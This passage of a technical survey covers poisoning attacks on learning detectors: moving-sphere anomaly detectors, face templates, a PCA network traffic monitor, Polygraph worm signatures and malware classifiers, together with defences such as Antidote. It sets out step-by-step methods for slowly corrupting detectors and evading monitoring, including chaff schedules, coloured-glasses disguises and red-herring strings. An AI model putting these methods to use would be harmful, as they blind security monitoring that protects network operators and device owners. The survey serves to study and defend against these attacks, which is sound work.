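Under the last rule, every attack point moves the centre by exactly 1/n of a radius, so after i points D = i/n. The hundredth point is as effective as the first. Discarding a random point has the same effect on average, and discarding the oldest is about as easy to exploit, because the attacker knows in advance which point will go. For a training set of 1,000, the two kinds of detector compare as follows:

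| Distance the centre must move | Attack points needed if the detector keeps everything | Attack points needed if it removes the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 radii | 105 | 100 |
| 0.5 radii | 649 | 500 |
| 1 radius | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 3 radii | 19,086 | 3,000 |

Keeping old data therefore protects well against a distant goal and hardly at all against a close one.

Discarding the nearest point seems safer but doesn't prevent the attack. An attacker who keeps sending similar points should mostly push out his own, so he has to choose each one carefully. Every stored point has a region around it that is closer to it than to any other stored point, and a new point anywhere in that region replaces it. The attacker looks for the place, inside both the sphere and one of these regions, that lies furthest ahead of the point it will replace. He also replaces any old point whose whole region is about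 to fall outside the sphere, because the detector would then never discard it and it would hold the centre back permanently.

Kloft and Laskov simulated this attack with 100 training points and between 2 and 100 features. The centre moved at a steady rate in every case. It moved about as far as in a detector that keeps every point when there were few features, and even faster than under the rule that removes the average when there were many. Real inputs such as network packets have many features, so the rule being tested provides no extra safety for them.

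### Clean traffic as a counterweight

A working detector receives normal traffic during an attack. Suppose the attacker supplies a share ν of the training points and the detector removes one point's worth of the average each time. An attack point pulls the centre forward by 1/n of a radius. A normal point pulls it back, on average by D/n, because normal traffic is still centred where it was before the attack. The further the centre has moved, the stronger the pull back, and the two forces balance when ν = (1 − ν)D. Kloft and Laskov prove that the average displacement after i points is

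D = (1 − (1 − (1−ν)/n)^i) · ν/(1−ν)

The distance an attacker can move the centre, measured in radii, rises towards ν/(1−ν), where ν is the attacker's share of the traffic, but never exceeds it however long the attack lasts. An attacker who supplies 5 per cent of the traffic can move the centre about 0.05 radii, one who supplies 20 per cent can move it 0.25, and one who supplies half can move it a full radius. If the harmful input lies further outside the sphere than this limit, prolonging the attack will not get it accepted.

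By the same formula, the attacker needs a share of D/(1+D) to move the centre by D. This limit has the same form as Kearns and Li's limit on overall error, but it protects against one chosen harmful input. It is also much stronger than the exponential bound, which only makes an attack take a great deal of effort. The improvement comes from the clean traffic, not from discarding old data, since a detector that kept all its data would approach the same balance, only more slowly.

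The calculation assumes that the detector accepts every normal point. In reality, as the sphere moves towards G, some normal points fall outside it on the other side. The detector rejects them, so they no longer pull the centre back, and the attack speeds up. But these rejections are also false alarms, which an operator can count. Kloft and Laskov propose resetting the detector to an earlier, safe state if the share of normal points it rejects exceeds some limit α. The average displacement is then at most

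(ν + α(1−ν)) / ((1−ν)(1−α))

With ν at 5 per cent and α at 0.5 per cent, this comes to 0.058 radii, compared with 0.053 if there were no false alarms. A fairly strict limit on false alarms therefore keeps nearly all of the protection.

To enforce the limit, the operator has to know which rejected inputs were normal. Kloft and Laskov suggest holding back new training data, for example for 24 hours, until there is enough to estimate the false alarm rate. The proof also assumes that normal traffic stays centred on the same spot, but operators retrain because normal traffic shifts. If it shifts for innocent reasons, false alarms also rise, and a reset would return the detector to a state that no longer fits the traffic.

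### The test on web traffic

Kloft and Laskov tested their results on requests to web servers. They recorded 145,069 requests over ten days at the Fraunhofer Institute FIRST in Germany and drew a sample of 2,950. For the harmful inputs, they used 20 exploits from Metasploit, a toolkit for testing systems for weaknesses. The detector described each request by the three-byte sequences in it. They set its radius so that only 0.1 per cent of normal requests fell outside.

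In the first experiment the attacker controlled all new data, and the detector held 250 points and discarded the nearest one. The attack succeeded for all 20 exploits, using between 5 and about 88 attack points, or 2 to 35 per cent of the size of the training set. The centre moved about half as fast as under the rule that removes the average, probably because the attacker could not always place his points where he wanted them. Few positions in the space correspond exactly to a real request. An attacker can get close by joining pieces of normal requests and can hide the result in a part of the request that the server ignores, but such requests become conspicuously long.

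The exploits were easy to get accepted because they lay close to the sphere. With a training set of 1,000, their typical distances outside it ranged from 0.058 radii, for an attack on the program ALT-N WebAdmin, to 0.179, for one on Microsoft's IIS web server. Even at 0.179 radii, an attacker would need 196 points against a detector that keeps everything and 179 against one that removes the average, so the exponential protection of the 2006 model would have made almost no difference for these exploits.

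The counterweight of clean traffic was worth much more. From the distances, the formula predicts that the attacker needs between 5.5 and 15.2 per cent of the traffic, depending on the exploit. Simulated attacks on the easiest and the hardest target agreed closely with this:

| Exploit | Predicted share needed | Attack failed at | Attack succeeded at |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALT-N WebAdmin | 5.5% | 4.5% | 6% |
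| IIS 5.0 WebDAV | 15.2% | 14% | 16% |

The researchers varied the attack's share of the traffic, tracked how many normal requests the detector rejected, and concluded that a false alarm limit of 0.5 per cent would not disrupt normal operation.

Kloft and Laskov consider the required share a significant obstacle at highly visible sites, where it would be expensive to generate so much traffic. It is a minor obstacle at a smaller site such as the institute's, which received about 14,500 requests a day. To make up 5.5 per cent of the total, an attacker would have to add about 840 requests a day. To make up 15.2 per cent, he would have to add about 2,600, or one every 33 seconds, which a single computer can easily send. With 16 per cent of the traffic and a training set of 1,000, by the formula, the IIS exploit would be inside the sphere after roughly 3,400 requests, well under a day's traffic.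 A larger training set would slow the attack, but only a limit on how much any one source contributes would lower the attacker's share.

### Faces that drift towards the attacker

Face recognition systems have the same reason to retrain as spam filters. People age, grow beards and change their glasses, so the images a system stored at enrollment gradually go out of date. Many systems therefore update this stored record, called a template, with images from later logins. A system that does so whenever a new image resembles the template closely enough is training on the inputs it accepts.

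In *Poisoning Adaptive Biometric Systems* (2012), Biggio, Fumera and colleagues applied the analysis of moving spheres to a face recognition system that retrains on the images it accepts. They photographed 40 people with a webcam, 60 times each, and stored the average of ten images as each person's template. The attacker claims to be the victim and shows the camera a series of fake faces, which could be printed on paper. The first looks like the victim, and each later one looks a little more like the attacker. Eventually the template is an average of images of the attacker's own face, and he can log in without a fake.

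The researchers simulated this for all 1,560 pairs of attacker and victim, using a template that loses part of its old average at each update. Most attacks replaced the template completely after 10 to 20 images. Before the attack, the system accepted an impostor about 1 per cent of the time. After five fake images, it accepted the attacker's real face 10 to 20 per cent of the time, and after ten, nearly half the time for most victims. If the template kept all its old data, the attacker needed many more images, though his chances still rose noticeably within the first few. Enrolling five images instead of ten halved the number of fake images he needed under either update rule.

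The system required a closer match to update the template than to log in, a safeguard many designers would choose. The researchers set the update threshold so strictly that no impostor in their tuning data met it. At this setting, most legitimate users never triggered an update, but the attacker still could, because he calculated each image to fall just within the limit.

This attacker knew the stored template exactly. *Pattern Recognition Systems under Attack* (Roli, Biggio and Fumera, 2013) also considers an attacker who has only a similar photograph of the victim, perhaps from a social network. In its example, this attacker still succeeded but needed more images than one with full knowledge. *Poisoning attacks to compromise face templates* (Biggio, Didaci and colleagues, 2013) reports that the attack also works when the system stores several templates per person and with other methods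 of comparing faces.

As the attack moved the template towards the attacker's face, it also moved it away from the victim's. In the 2012 experiments, after five fake images the system still recognised victims about as often as before, but after ten it recognised them much less often. A user whose phone stops recognising him will probably enrol again, which deletes the poisoned template.

### Biometric backdoors

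In *Biometric Backdoors*, Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic (2019) raise a more basic objection to the earlier attacks. If a system accepts printed faces, an attacker can hold up a photograph of the victim whenever he wants to get in, so he has little reason to poison the system. They therefore studied an attacker who has to appear in person and can change his looks only by wearing glasses with brightly coloured frames. They also wanted the system to keep accepting the victim as well as the attacker, so that nobody would notice the attack.

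The systems they attacked used neural networks that turn a photograph into a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. Photographs of the same person produce similar lists, so each face occupies its own region of a space, much like the points in the sphere model. The attacker knows the network and has one photograph of the victim, but he does not know the template or exactly where the system draws its limit. The attack proceeds in four steps:

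1. He calculates a series of colour patterns for the frames, each of which makes the network place his face a little closer to the victim's.
2. He practises on other people's photographs to estimate how close a face must be before the system accepts it.
3. He shows his face with the pattern that should just pass. If the system accepts it, it adds the image to the template.
4. The limit has now moved towards his own face, so he repeats the process with a weaker disguise until he needs none.

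When the attacker relied on the estimates from step 2, the system accepted his image about 80 per cent of the time. A high acceptance rate matters because phones commonly lock out face recognition after several failures.

The researchers tested 1,000 attacker-victim pairs on three networks, with ten enrolled images per victim. They counted an attack as successful if the system then accepted more than half of the photographs of the attacker without glasses. The ranges in the table cover the three networks.

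| How the system compares a new face with the template | Success after 1 injection | After 3 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the average of all stored images | 1–4% | 9–20% | 77–97% |
| With the average, counting recent images more | 6–12% | 55–86% | 95–100% |
| With the closest stored image | 38–61% | 93–98% | 95–100% |
| With the closest stored image, counting recent images more | 86–98% | 97–100% | 97–100% |

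None of these systems deleted old images, but counting recent ones more is a mild form of forgetting. When the system used the average, this alone raised the success rate after three injections from at most 20 per cent to at least 55. (A third method of comparison, a one-class support vector machine, did not fit the pattern entirely. There, extra weight on recent images helped the attacker at first but lowered his success rate after ten injections from 81–94 per cent to 71–80.)

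Comparing a new image only with the closest stored one is especially dangerous because the victim's genuine images no longer dilute the attacker's. If the system averages its stored images, one planted image added to ten genuine ones has a weight of one eleventh. If it uses only the closest image, each image it accepts becomes the centre of a new sphere within which it accepts others, so a single image can move the limit by a whole radius.

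Even the plain average failed within ten injections, which shows how close the faces were. By the formula for a detector that keeps every point, adding ten attack points to ten clean ones can move the centre by at most ln 2, or about 0.69 radii, which was enough for most pairs. Each user also has only ten clean images, compared with the web server's thousand clean requests, so a handful of attack images can outweigh them.

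The systems still recognised their real users almost as well as before and accepted hardly any more strangers. Keeping the old images slowed the attack, but it also kept the victim's face in the template, so the victim had no reason to suspect anything.

Several things would make a real attack harder. The researchers added the glasses to photographs digitally, covering about 9 per cent of the image, instead of having people wear them. With real glasses, lighting and pose would make the result less predictable, although the method is designed to allow for both. The attacker also needs to know the network. When he prepared his disguise on a different network, the success rate after ten injections fell to around 15 per cent, even though the researchers let him make his practice estimates on the system under attack.

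The attacker also needs physical access to the victim's device and a disguise good enough to unlock it. These systems used the same threshold for updates as for logins, so each image he plants also unlocks the device. Poisoning lets him turn a single period of access into lasting access without a disguise.

### Checking the direction of updates

Kloft and Laskov's limit on false alarms would not stop this attack, because the system rejects its real user hardly more often than before. Lovisotto and colleagues instead check the direction of each update. Poisoned images all pull the template towards the same person, while a user's own images should scatter around the centre. They draw a line from the centre of the template to each of two successive new images and measure the angle between the lines. If the angle is too small, the system discards both images.

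It caught more than 99 per cent of attacks at the second injection, when a system using the plain average still accepted the attacker less than 6 per cent of the time. But it also flagged between 5 and 8 per cent of legitimate updates. For people wearing glasses or sunglasses, it flagged between 11 and 15 per cent, because glasses shift every image of a face in a similar direction. Users who have just bought new glasses are among the most likely to have an update refused, even though they need it most.

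These results probably overstate the protection. The test compares successive updates, and in the experiment all the attacker's images came one after another. If an attacker borrowed a colleague's phone for a minute each week, the owner would log in dozens of times between injections, so the test would never compare two of the attacker's images. The test also comes too late for a system that uses the closest stored image, because one injection was often enough there and the attacker then had no need to make a second.

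A system can avoid the problem by requiring separate confirmation of the user's identity before it learns from a new image. Lovisotto and colleagues report that Microsoft's Windows Hello asks for the user's PIN or password before it updates the template, while Apple's Face ID updates it automatically after a successful login if the image is good enough. They did not test either product. An attacker with coloured glasses cannot supply the PIN, but asking for it means users must do some of the typing that face recognition was meant to spare them.

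## A network traffic monitor poisoned a little more each week

An attacker misleads the detectors in the previous section by shifting where they expect normal inputs to lie. Other detectors learn how normal data vary, and an attacker can mislead them by adding variation. The Berkeley group tested this in *ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) on a monitor for backbone networks, the high-capacity networks that carry internet traffic between cities. The monitor is meant to detect denial-of-service attacks, which flood a victim with traffic. Before the flood, the attacker sends junk traffic, called chaff, along the same route. The monitor trains on the chaff and then misses the flood. This is an integrity attack on the monitor, even though the flood itself denies service to its victim.

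### What the monitor learns

Lakhina, Crovella and Diot proposed the monitor in 2004. A backbone network consists of nodes, typically one per city, and links between them. All the traffic that enters at one node and leaves at another forms a flow. Abilene, a network for American universities, had 12 nodes and 12 × 12 = 144 flows, including traffic that enters and leaves at the same node. The monitor measures only the total traffic on each link, where many flows mix. Abilene had 15 links between nodes, each measured in both directions, plus one connection into and one out of each node, which makes 54 measurements every five minutes.

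A flood adds traffic to every link on its route, but on any one link the increase may be hard to distinguish from normal variation. Normal variation follows patterns shared across links. For example, most links are busy at the same times of day, so an increase on only three links is suspicious even if the total on each is unremarkable.

The monitor finds the common patterns with principal component analysis (PCA). It treats the 54 measurements from one interval as a point in 54-dimensional space and subtracts the average of all points. The first principal component is the direction of greatest variation among the points. The second is the direction of greatest variation at right angles to the first, and so on. On Abilene, four components captured most of the variation.

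When a new measurement x arrives, the monitor removes everything these components can explain and looks at the size of the remainder, the residual:

r = (I − VVᵀ)(x − c)

Here c is the average, the columns of V are the four components, and I is the identity matrix. The monitor raises an alarm if the squared length of r exceeds a threshold Q, which depends on how large the residuals were in training.

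Traffic patterns drift, so the monitor retrains every week on the previous week's measurements. In the tests of slow poisoning, it discarded every interval it had flagged as anomalous before it retrained on the rest. This is self-training, and nobody labels the data. Huang and colleagues note that the lack of labels gives the attacker a lot of freedom. He only needs the monitor not to flag his traffic, whereas a pseudospammer has to get a person to accept his mail as ham.

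### How chaff hides a flood

Suppose a network has only two links, A and B, whose traffic varies independently, and the monitor keeps one component. The standard deviation of traffic is 10 units on A and 2 units on B, so the component points along A. A flood of 30 units on B then leaves a residual of 30, far outside the normal range.

The attacker now adds 30 units to B in a random half of the intervals for a week. This raises the standard deviation on B to about 15, which is more than on A, so after retraining the component points along B. Large changes on B now count as normal, and the same flood adds nothing to the residual. The ordinary variation on A, which the component used to explain, now counts as residual, so the monitor also becomes less accurate on normal traffic.

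In a real network a flow crosses several links, and chaff usually turns the components partway towards the flow instead of replacing one. Even without an attack, the normal pattern included so much of the variation in two Abilene flows, those between Chicago and Los Angeles, that a flood along them barely increased the residual. For 99 per cent of the flows, each unit of flood traffic typically added at least one unit to the residual. The attacker uses chaff to make his chosen flow more like the two exceptions.

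The attacker cannot add training examples as a spammer can, because there is only one per five-minute interval. But he can alter as many of them as he likes, by any amount the links can carry. A token is either in an email or not, whereas a traffic measurement can be very large. Variance depends on the square of the deviation, so one burst of 100 units above the average adds as much to it as a hundred bursts of 10. The researchers therefore measured the attacker's effort by how much his chaff raised the average traffic on the links along the target route.

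### Three levels of knowledge

The attacker controls a router, or some customers' computers, at the node where the flood will enter. He can add traffic, but he cannot delay or delete anyone else's or falsify the measurements that routers report. Rubinstein and colleagues compared three versions of this attacker.

The uninformed attacker knows nothing about the traffic. In each interval he decides at random whether to send a fixed amount of chaff.

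The locally informed attacker can see the current traffic x on the link where he enters the network. He sends chaff only when x is above some level α, usually the average, and the amount is

(x − α)^θ

where θ sets the strength of the attack. If the average is 100 and θ is 1.2, he adds about 16 units when traffic stands at 110 and about 84 when it stands at 140. The advantage over random chaff follows from the formula for the variance of a sum:

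Var(x + chaff) = Var(x) + Var(chaff) + 2 Cov(x, chaff)

The last term is zero for random chaff, which is unrelated to the existing traffic. If the attacker instead adds more chaff when traffic is higher, the term is positive, and the same volume of chaff adds more variance.

The globally informed attacker knows the traffic on every link, including future traffic, and can send chaff anywhere. No real attacker could do this, but the case gives an idea of how far such poisoning can go. The researchers simplified the attacker's problem to choosing the chaff A that maximises the length of (X + A)R, where X holds the week's link measurements and R marks the links on the target route, for a limited total amount of chaff. The solution puts all the chaff on the target route and none on other flows, even a very large one that dominates the components and shares links with the target. The attacker's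 extra knowledge therefore only helps him choose when to send the chaff. The simplification assumes that the main components all have equal variance, which Nelson admits is untrue of real traffic.

### One poisoned week

The group used measurements that Abilene recorded from March to September 2004, and chose the two consecutive weeks on which the unpoisoned monitor had done best. They poisoned the traffic along one flow in the first week, which was in August, and trained the monitor on that week's data. They then simulated a flood along the same flow in every five-minute interval of the second week. They repeated this for all 144 flows, which makes about 290,000 simulated floods for each level of chaff.

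Without poisoning, the monitor missed 3.67 per cent of the floods. When chaff raised the average traffic on the affected links by 10 per cent, it missed 28 per cent of the locally informed attacker's floods and 38 per cent of the globally informed attacker's. The uninformed attacker was the least successful. With about 30 per cent chaff, the globally informed attacker evaded the monitor 90 per cent of the time, though that much extra traffic might well give him away. In an earlier version of the test, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) found that 4 per cent more traffic was enough to double the share of missed floods (*Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*).

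Rubinstein and colleagues point out that an attacker with only a 28 per cent chance of success after a week's preparation could try several times. But each failed attempt would raise an alarm within five minutes, so repeated attempts suit an attacker who wants to do damage more than one who needs to stay hidden.

Changing the monitor's threshold would not have fixed the problem. The researchers checked this by estimating the probability that a random flood produces a larger residual than a random normal interval, which is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for random guessing. With 20 per cent chaff from the locally informed attacker, the monitor's average was already close to 0.5, and when residuals overlap this much, no threshold can separate floods from ordinary traffic. Using more than four components does not help either, according to the 2008 paper, presumably because each extra component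 adds a direction in which the monitor tolerates large changes.

### The boiling frog attack

A sudden 10 or 20 per cent increase in traffic is risky for the attacker, so the researchers also considered one who spreads the poisoning over many weeks. They called this the boiling frog attack, after the folk tale that a frog will stay in water that heats up slowly enough. In 2009, Chan-Tin, Feldman and colleagues presented *The Frog-Boiling Attack*, which describes an attack on systems that estimate delays between computers.

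The attack on the traffic monitor runs as follows:

1. The monitor trains on a week of clean traffic.
2. During the next week the attacker adds a little chaff along his target route. The monitor flags some of the affected intervals and discards them.
3. The monitor retrains on the remaining intervals, most of which still contain their chaff, and its components turn slightly towards the target flow.
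4. The attacker sends more chaff the following week. The monitor has become used to the earlier amount, so it accepts most of the new chaff too.
5. When the monitor misses enough, the attacker stops sending chaff and launches the flood.

The traffic monitor retrains on only the last week of data, so old chaff doesn't weaken the effect of new chaff, as it does with a moving sphere that keeps all its data. This also means that if the attacker stops adding chaff for a week before the flood, the monitor retrains on clean traffic and he loses his progress.

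Rubinstein and colleagues tried four schedules for the locally informed attacker, in which average traffic on the affected links grew by 1, 2, 5 or 15 per cent each week. With 15 per cent growth, the share of missed floods rose from 3.67 per cent to more than 70 per cent in three weeks. With 5 per cent growth, it reached 50 per cent in the same time. With 2 per cent growth, the attacker needed up to ten weeks to pass 50 per cent, and with 1 per cent, longer still.

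The slower schedules were harder to notice. At 1, 2 and 5 per cent, the monitor rejected only about 5 per cent of the chaff each week. At 15 per cent, it rejected much more at first, and an operator who investigated those alarms might have discovered the attack. But after about a month the rejection rate had fallen to the level of the other schedules, because the monitor had learned to treat the chaff as normal.

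*Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors*, a short paper on the same experiments, describes the boiling frog attack as using much less chaff for a moderately longer attack, but this is true only of the increase in any one week. To make the monitor miss half the floods, a one-week attack needs about 18 per cent more traffic all at once, while the slow attack never adds more than about 5 per cent to the previous week's level. Growth of 5 per cent a week compounds to nearly 16 per cent by the third week, and the chaff sent over the three weeks totals about 31 per cent of a normal week's traffic, more than in the one-week attack. At 2 per cent a week for ten weeks, the total is more than a full week's normal traffic. The advantage for the attacker is that no week looks very different from the one before. An operator who compares traffic only with last week's will probably miss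 the attack, and would have a better chance of noticing it by comparing with the level three months ago.

These figures come from simulated traffic because the six months of Abilene data changed so much that the monitor often performed badly from one week to the next even without an attack. The researchers fitted daily and weekly cycles to one real week, added random noise and occasional bursts, and generated as many similar weeks as they needed. Nelson argues that steady traffic is the easiest case for the monitor, so an attack that works there should work in practice too.

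This is plausible but not certain. Natural changes could hide the chaff, but they could also undo some of the attacker's work by turning the components in other directions. The failure on the original data also makes it unclear how much protection there was for an attacker to remove. Ringberg, Soule and colleagues had already found in *Sensitivity of PCA for Traffic Anomaly Detection* that such monitors are difficult to tune in practice, even when nobody is trying to mislead them.

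### Antidote

RONI would be awkward to use here because nobody labels the traffic. Rubinstein and colleagues changed the learning method instead. Their monitor, Antidote, uses robust statistics, which are methods for making estimates that a minority of bad data cannot change much.

Take the five numbers 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12. Their mean and median are both 10, and their standard deviation is about 1.6. If an attacker changes the 12 to 100, the mean rises to 27.6 and the standard deviation to about 40, but the median is still 10. Spread has a counterpart to the median, called the median absolute deviation (MAD):

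MAD = 1.4826 × median of |xᵢ − median(x)|

The constant makes the MAD agree with the standard deviation for normally distributed data. For the five numbers, the MAD is about 1.5 before and after the change. An attacker has to control half of the data to push the MAD to any value he likes, but he can do the same to the standard deviation with one sufficiently extreme number.

Antidote centres the data on the spatial median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the measurements, instead of the mean. It then looks for the directions with the largest MAD instead of the largest variance. Nobody knows an efficient way to find these directions exactly, so Antidote uses PCA-GRID, an approximate method that Croux and colleagues published in 2007. PCA-GRID starts from one direction, tries a range of angles between it and each axis in turn, keeps the best, and repeats the search with smaller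 angles. After finding a component, it removes that direction from the data and searches for the next.

The third replacement is the alarm threshold. The original formula assumes that residuals roughly follow a normal distribution, but the researchers found many more large residuals than that distribution predicts. With PCA-GRID, the old formula set the threshold so low that the monitor would have flagged far too much ordinary traffic. Antidote therefore uses a Laplace distribution, in which large values are more common, and fits it with the median and the MAD. The threshold that one value in a thousand exceeds is 3.1 standard deviations above the mean for a normal distribution and 4.4 for a Laplace distribution.

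In the test with one poisoned week, Antidote missed about half as many floods as the original monitor at every level of chaff. With 10 per cent chaff from the locally informed attacker, it would miss around 14 per cent of floods, still nearly four times the original monitor's miss rate on clean traffic. Its overall ability to tell floods from normal traffic suffered much less. With 10 per cent chaff, that ability remained close to ideal and was better than the original's for most of the 144 flows. On the few flows where the original did better, both monitors worked very well.

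On clean traffic, Antidote did slightly worse than the original, a difference Nelson calls insignificant. With 5 per cent chaff, it already did better. An operator who thinks poisoning is at all likely therefore loses very little by using Antidote.

The globally informed attacker, who had been the most dangerous to the original monitor, did worst against Antidote because his chaff was designed to increase variance, which Antidote does not measure. The uninformed attacker's random chaff held up best, though its effect was small. It shifts about half of the intervals by the same amount, which makes it hard for any method to tell which half is normal. This also shows a limit of the 50 per cent guarantee, which concerns how many data points the attacker controls. An attacker who can add traffic at any time can alter all of them a little.

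The difference was larger for the boiling frog attack:

| Weekly traffic growth | Floods missed by the original monitor | Chaff it rejected | Floods missed by Antidote | Chaff Antidote rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Rose slowly over many weeks | About 5% | Under 20% after ten weeks | About 9% |
| 2% | Over 50% after ten weeks | About 5% | Under 20% after ten weeks | About 9% |
| 5% | 50% after three weeks | About 5% | Peaked after a few weeks, then fell | Rose over time |
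| 15% | Over 70% after three weeks | More at first, about 5% after a month | Peaked after a few weeks, then fell | Rose to most of it within weeks |

Against the faster schedules, Antidote recovered while the attack was still going on. Its components turned so little that the growing chaff soon stood out, and discarding more of it made the next week's training data cleaner. In the original monitor, each week's chaff made it accept more the following week. An attacker facing Antidote therefore has to increase the chaff slowly, and even after ten weeks at 2 per cent growth, at least four out of five floods set off the alarm.

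None of these attackers designed their chaff to defeat Antidote. An attacker who did might be more successful, as Koh and colleagues were against data cleaning in spam filters. Nelson thinks poisoning is unlikely to make Antidote useless, because Antidote uses robust estimates, but leaves open how much damage the worst possible attack could do.

### Slow poisoning of newer detectors

Many newer detectors use neural networks. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) tested an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct normal measurements, so that a poor reconstruction signals an anomaly. PCA does something similar with straight lines. The autoencoder monitored sensor data from a water treatment plant and kept retraining, and poisoning failed for all ten relevant attacks in the dataset. The paper took this as a sign that such detectors are more robust than malware or image classifiers,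 which was too optimistic, because later research successfully poisoned neural network detectors that retrain on industrial data.

According to *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026), researchers have studied evasion of industrial detectors far more than corruption of their training. Most poisoning studies concern detectors that learn continuously, but many operators instead retrain occasionally on archived logs that someone has selected. The person selecting the logs has a chance to notice poisoned data, but a slow change is hard to see in logs too.

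A neural network that trains only on new data tends to lose what it learned before, so developers often store some old examples and mix them into every update. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) warns that one corrupted example in this store keeps doing harm, because the detector relies on the store at every future update. Chaff stops affecting the traffic monitor after a clean week, but it may keep affecting a detector with such a store. *METANOIA* (2025) presents an intrusion detector that replays old data in this way, and acknowledges that this makes the detector more sensitive to poisoning. It also reports that only one earlier detector of this type had been thoroughly tested for poisoning, and then only for software installation.

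*Online AutoML* (2026) tested whether concept-drift alarms also reveal poisoning in a detector that learns continuously from the traffic of internet-connected devices. When the attacker flipped labels, no alarm coincided with a poisoned example. When he added noise to the data, alarms occasionally did. At a poisoning rate of 0.4, for instance, one of 24 alarms coincided with a poisoned example in the ordinary version of one detector, as did one of two in a version trained to resist attacks. This is a strict test, because a drift alarm usually needs several errors to build up and may come some time after the examples that caused them. Even so, an operator who inspected only the data at the moment of each alarm would have found almost none of the poisoned examples.

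Drift detectors are also models that an attacker can target. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, tested malware classifiers together with the drift detectors that monitor them, and found that attacks designed for the classifier affect the drift detector differently. An operator therefore has to test both together, because testing the classifier alone does not show whether the drift detector would detect the attack.

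## Worm and malware detectors misled by correctly labelled samples

The traffic monitor trained on unlabelled data, and spammers supplied many of the labels that webmail filters trained on. But attacks on two other kinds of detector work even when every training example is labelled correctly, because a label gives an example's class without showing which of its features put it there.

### How Polygraph learned to recognise a worm

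A worm is a program that copies itself between computers on a network by exploiting a software flaw. Because a worm can spread faster than analysts can write rules against it, researchers built systems that learn such rules, called signatures, from captured traffic. The earliest systems relied on copies of a worm being nearly identical. A polymorphic worm defeats them by encrypting or scrambling each copy differently.

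Newsome, Karp and Song pointed out in *Polygraph* (2005) that even a worm that varies its code from copy to copy must keep certain strings of bytes in every copy, or the exploit will not work. Their system, also called Polygraph, therefore builds a signature from several short strings. It compares a suspicious pool of captured worm traffic with an innocuous pool of ordinary traffic. The simplest version, the conjunction learner, builds its signature from every string that occurs in all the suspicious samples, and the filter blocks any traffic that contains all of these strings.

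A year later, in *Paragraph* (2006), Newsome, Karp and Song attacked their own system, Polygraph. They assumed that the suspicious pool contains only real worm samples. This assumption is realistic because a specially equipped server can trace whether incoming data takes control of its software. Such tracing is too slow for all traffic but accurate enough to label training samples. The assumption also rules out an earlier attack on Polygraph, in which the attacker got harmless traffic into the suspicious pool.

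### The red herring attack

Suppose that an exploit needs the strings A and B. The attacker adds two more, X and Y, which do nothing, and later leaves them out one at a time:

| Worm version | Strings it contains | Signature when it appears | Outcome | Signature after its capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A, B, X, Y | None | Spreads | A, B, X and Y |
| Second | A, B, X | A, B, X and Y | Spreads | A, B and X |
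| Third | A, B | A, B and X | Spreads | A and B |
| Fourth | A, B | A and B | Blocked | A and B |

Every captured sample is a worm, and each signature matches all the samples captured so far. The signatures fail only because they require strings that the next version of the worm can omit.

If the learner keeps its old samples, the attack ends when the attacker has no needless strings left, because a single old sample without X keeps X out of the signature for good. A learner that trained only on the latest captures would start requiring X again as soon as the attacker put it back, and he could repeat the cycle forever.

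Newsome and colleagues took a real exploit against the ATPhttpd web server and divided the exploit's 800 bytes of padding into 400 unnecessary two-byte strings. If the attacker drops one string each time a new signature appears, every signature is useless until the learner has captured 400 samples. The attacker has to find out when a new signature is in use, but reacting late does little harm, and dropping a string too early only wastes that string.

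A simpler version needs no such feedback. Each copy of the worm includes each needless string with probability p. With α needless strings and s captured samples, about αp^s of the strings occur in every sample by chance and end up in the signature. A new copy evades the signature unless it contains all of them, so the expected share of missed worms is

F = 1 − p^(αp^s)

With 400 strings and p = 0.995, the filter still misses 70 per cent of new copies after 100 captures. The researchers ran Polygraph on worm samples built this way, and the results matched the formula.

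The damage estimates come from a model of a worm that tries internet addresses at random. A million computers are vulnerable, and the learner captures samples at 1,000 addresses. Without red herrings, Polygraph needs about five samples and stops the worm after it has infected about 5,000 computers, or 0.5 per cent. If the worm drops 400 red herrings one by one, it infects 330,000, or 33 per cent. The randomised version infects 305,000 with p = 0.999.

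Between one capture and the next, the worm has about one chance in 1,000 of hitting any particular vulnerable computer, so after 400 captures it has reached 1 − e^(−400/1,000), or 33 per cent, of them. By the same calculation, monitoring 10,000 addresses would limit the infection to about 4 per cent, but an attacker could offset this by using 4,000 strings, for instance by adding meaningless headers to his web requests. The model also assumes that each new signature reaches every computer instantly, which favours the defender.

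### Learners that do not require every feature

The conjunction learner is unusually easy to mislead because it requires every string its samples have in common. Hamsa, a later system, stops adding strings once a signature causes few enough false alarms on ordinary traffic. After 100 samples of the randomised worm, Hamsa missed 5 per cent of new copies, while Polygraph missed 70 per cent.

Polygraph had a second learner, which scores strings much as a spam filter scores words. Red herrings do not work against it because it sets its threshold from ordinary traffic. They raise the scores of worms that contain them, but a worm without them still scores high enough for the filter to block it.

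Newsome and colleagues found another attack on this learner that also uses correctly labelled worms. The attacker picks strings that occur together in a small share of legitimate requests. For example, he might pick ten that occur together in 5 per cent of them and put a random three in each copy of the worm. Each string then occurs in 30 per cent of worm samples and 5 per cent of legitimate requests, so the learner multiplies the score by six whenever it finds one. A legitimate request with all ten gets a factor of 6¹⁰, while a worm gets only 6³, multiplied by whatever factor the exploit's own strings contribute. The legitimate request therefore scores at least as high as the worm unless the exploit's strings occur together in fewer than one in 6⁷, or about 280,000, legitimate requests.

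The defender must then either block 5 per cent of legitimate requests or let every copy of the worm through. More samples do not help, because they have the same proportions. Changing the learner therefore removed one attack but exposed the system to another, which may be worse because red herrings eventually run out. The later paper *Limits of Learning-based Signature* presents lower bounds on how quickly any such system can learn a correct signature when an adversary supplies the samples.

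### Harmless files that carry a trigger

Malware classifiers, which sort files into malicious and harmless, learn from a much larger public supply. Security companies often train them on files that anyone can submit to an online scanning service such as VirusTotal. The service runs many antivirus programs on each file, and their verdicts become its label. Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, showed how an attacker could use this supply without controlling a single label:

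1. He chooses a trigger, a combination of a few feature values that he can give to almost any file.
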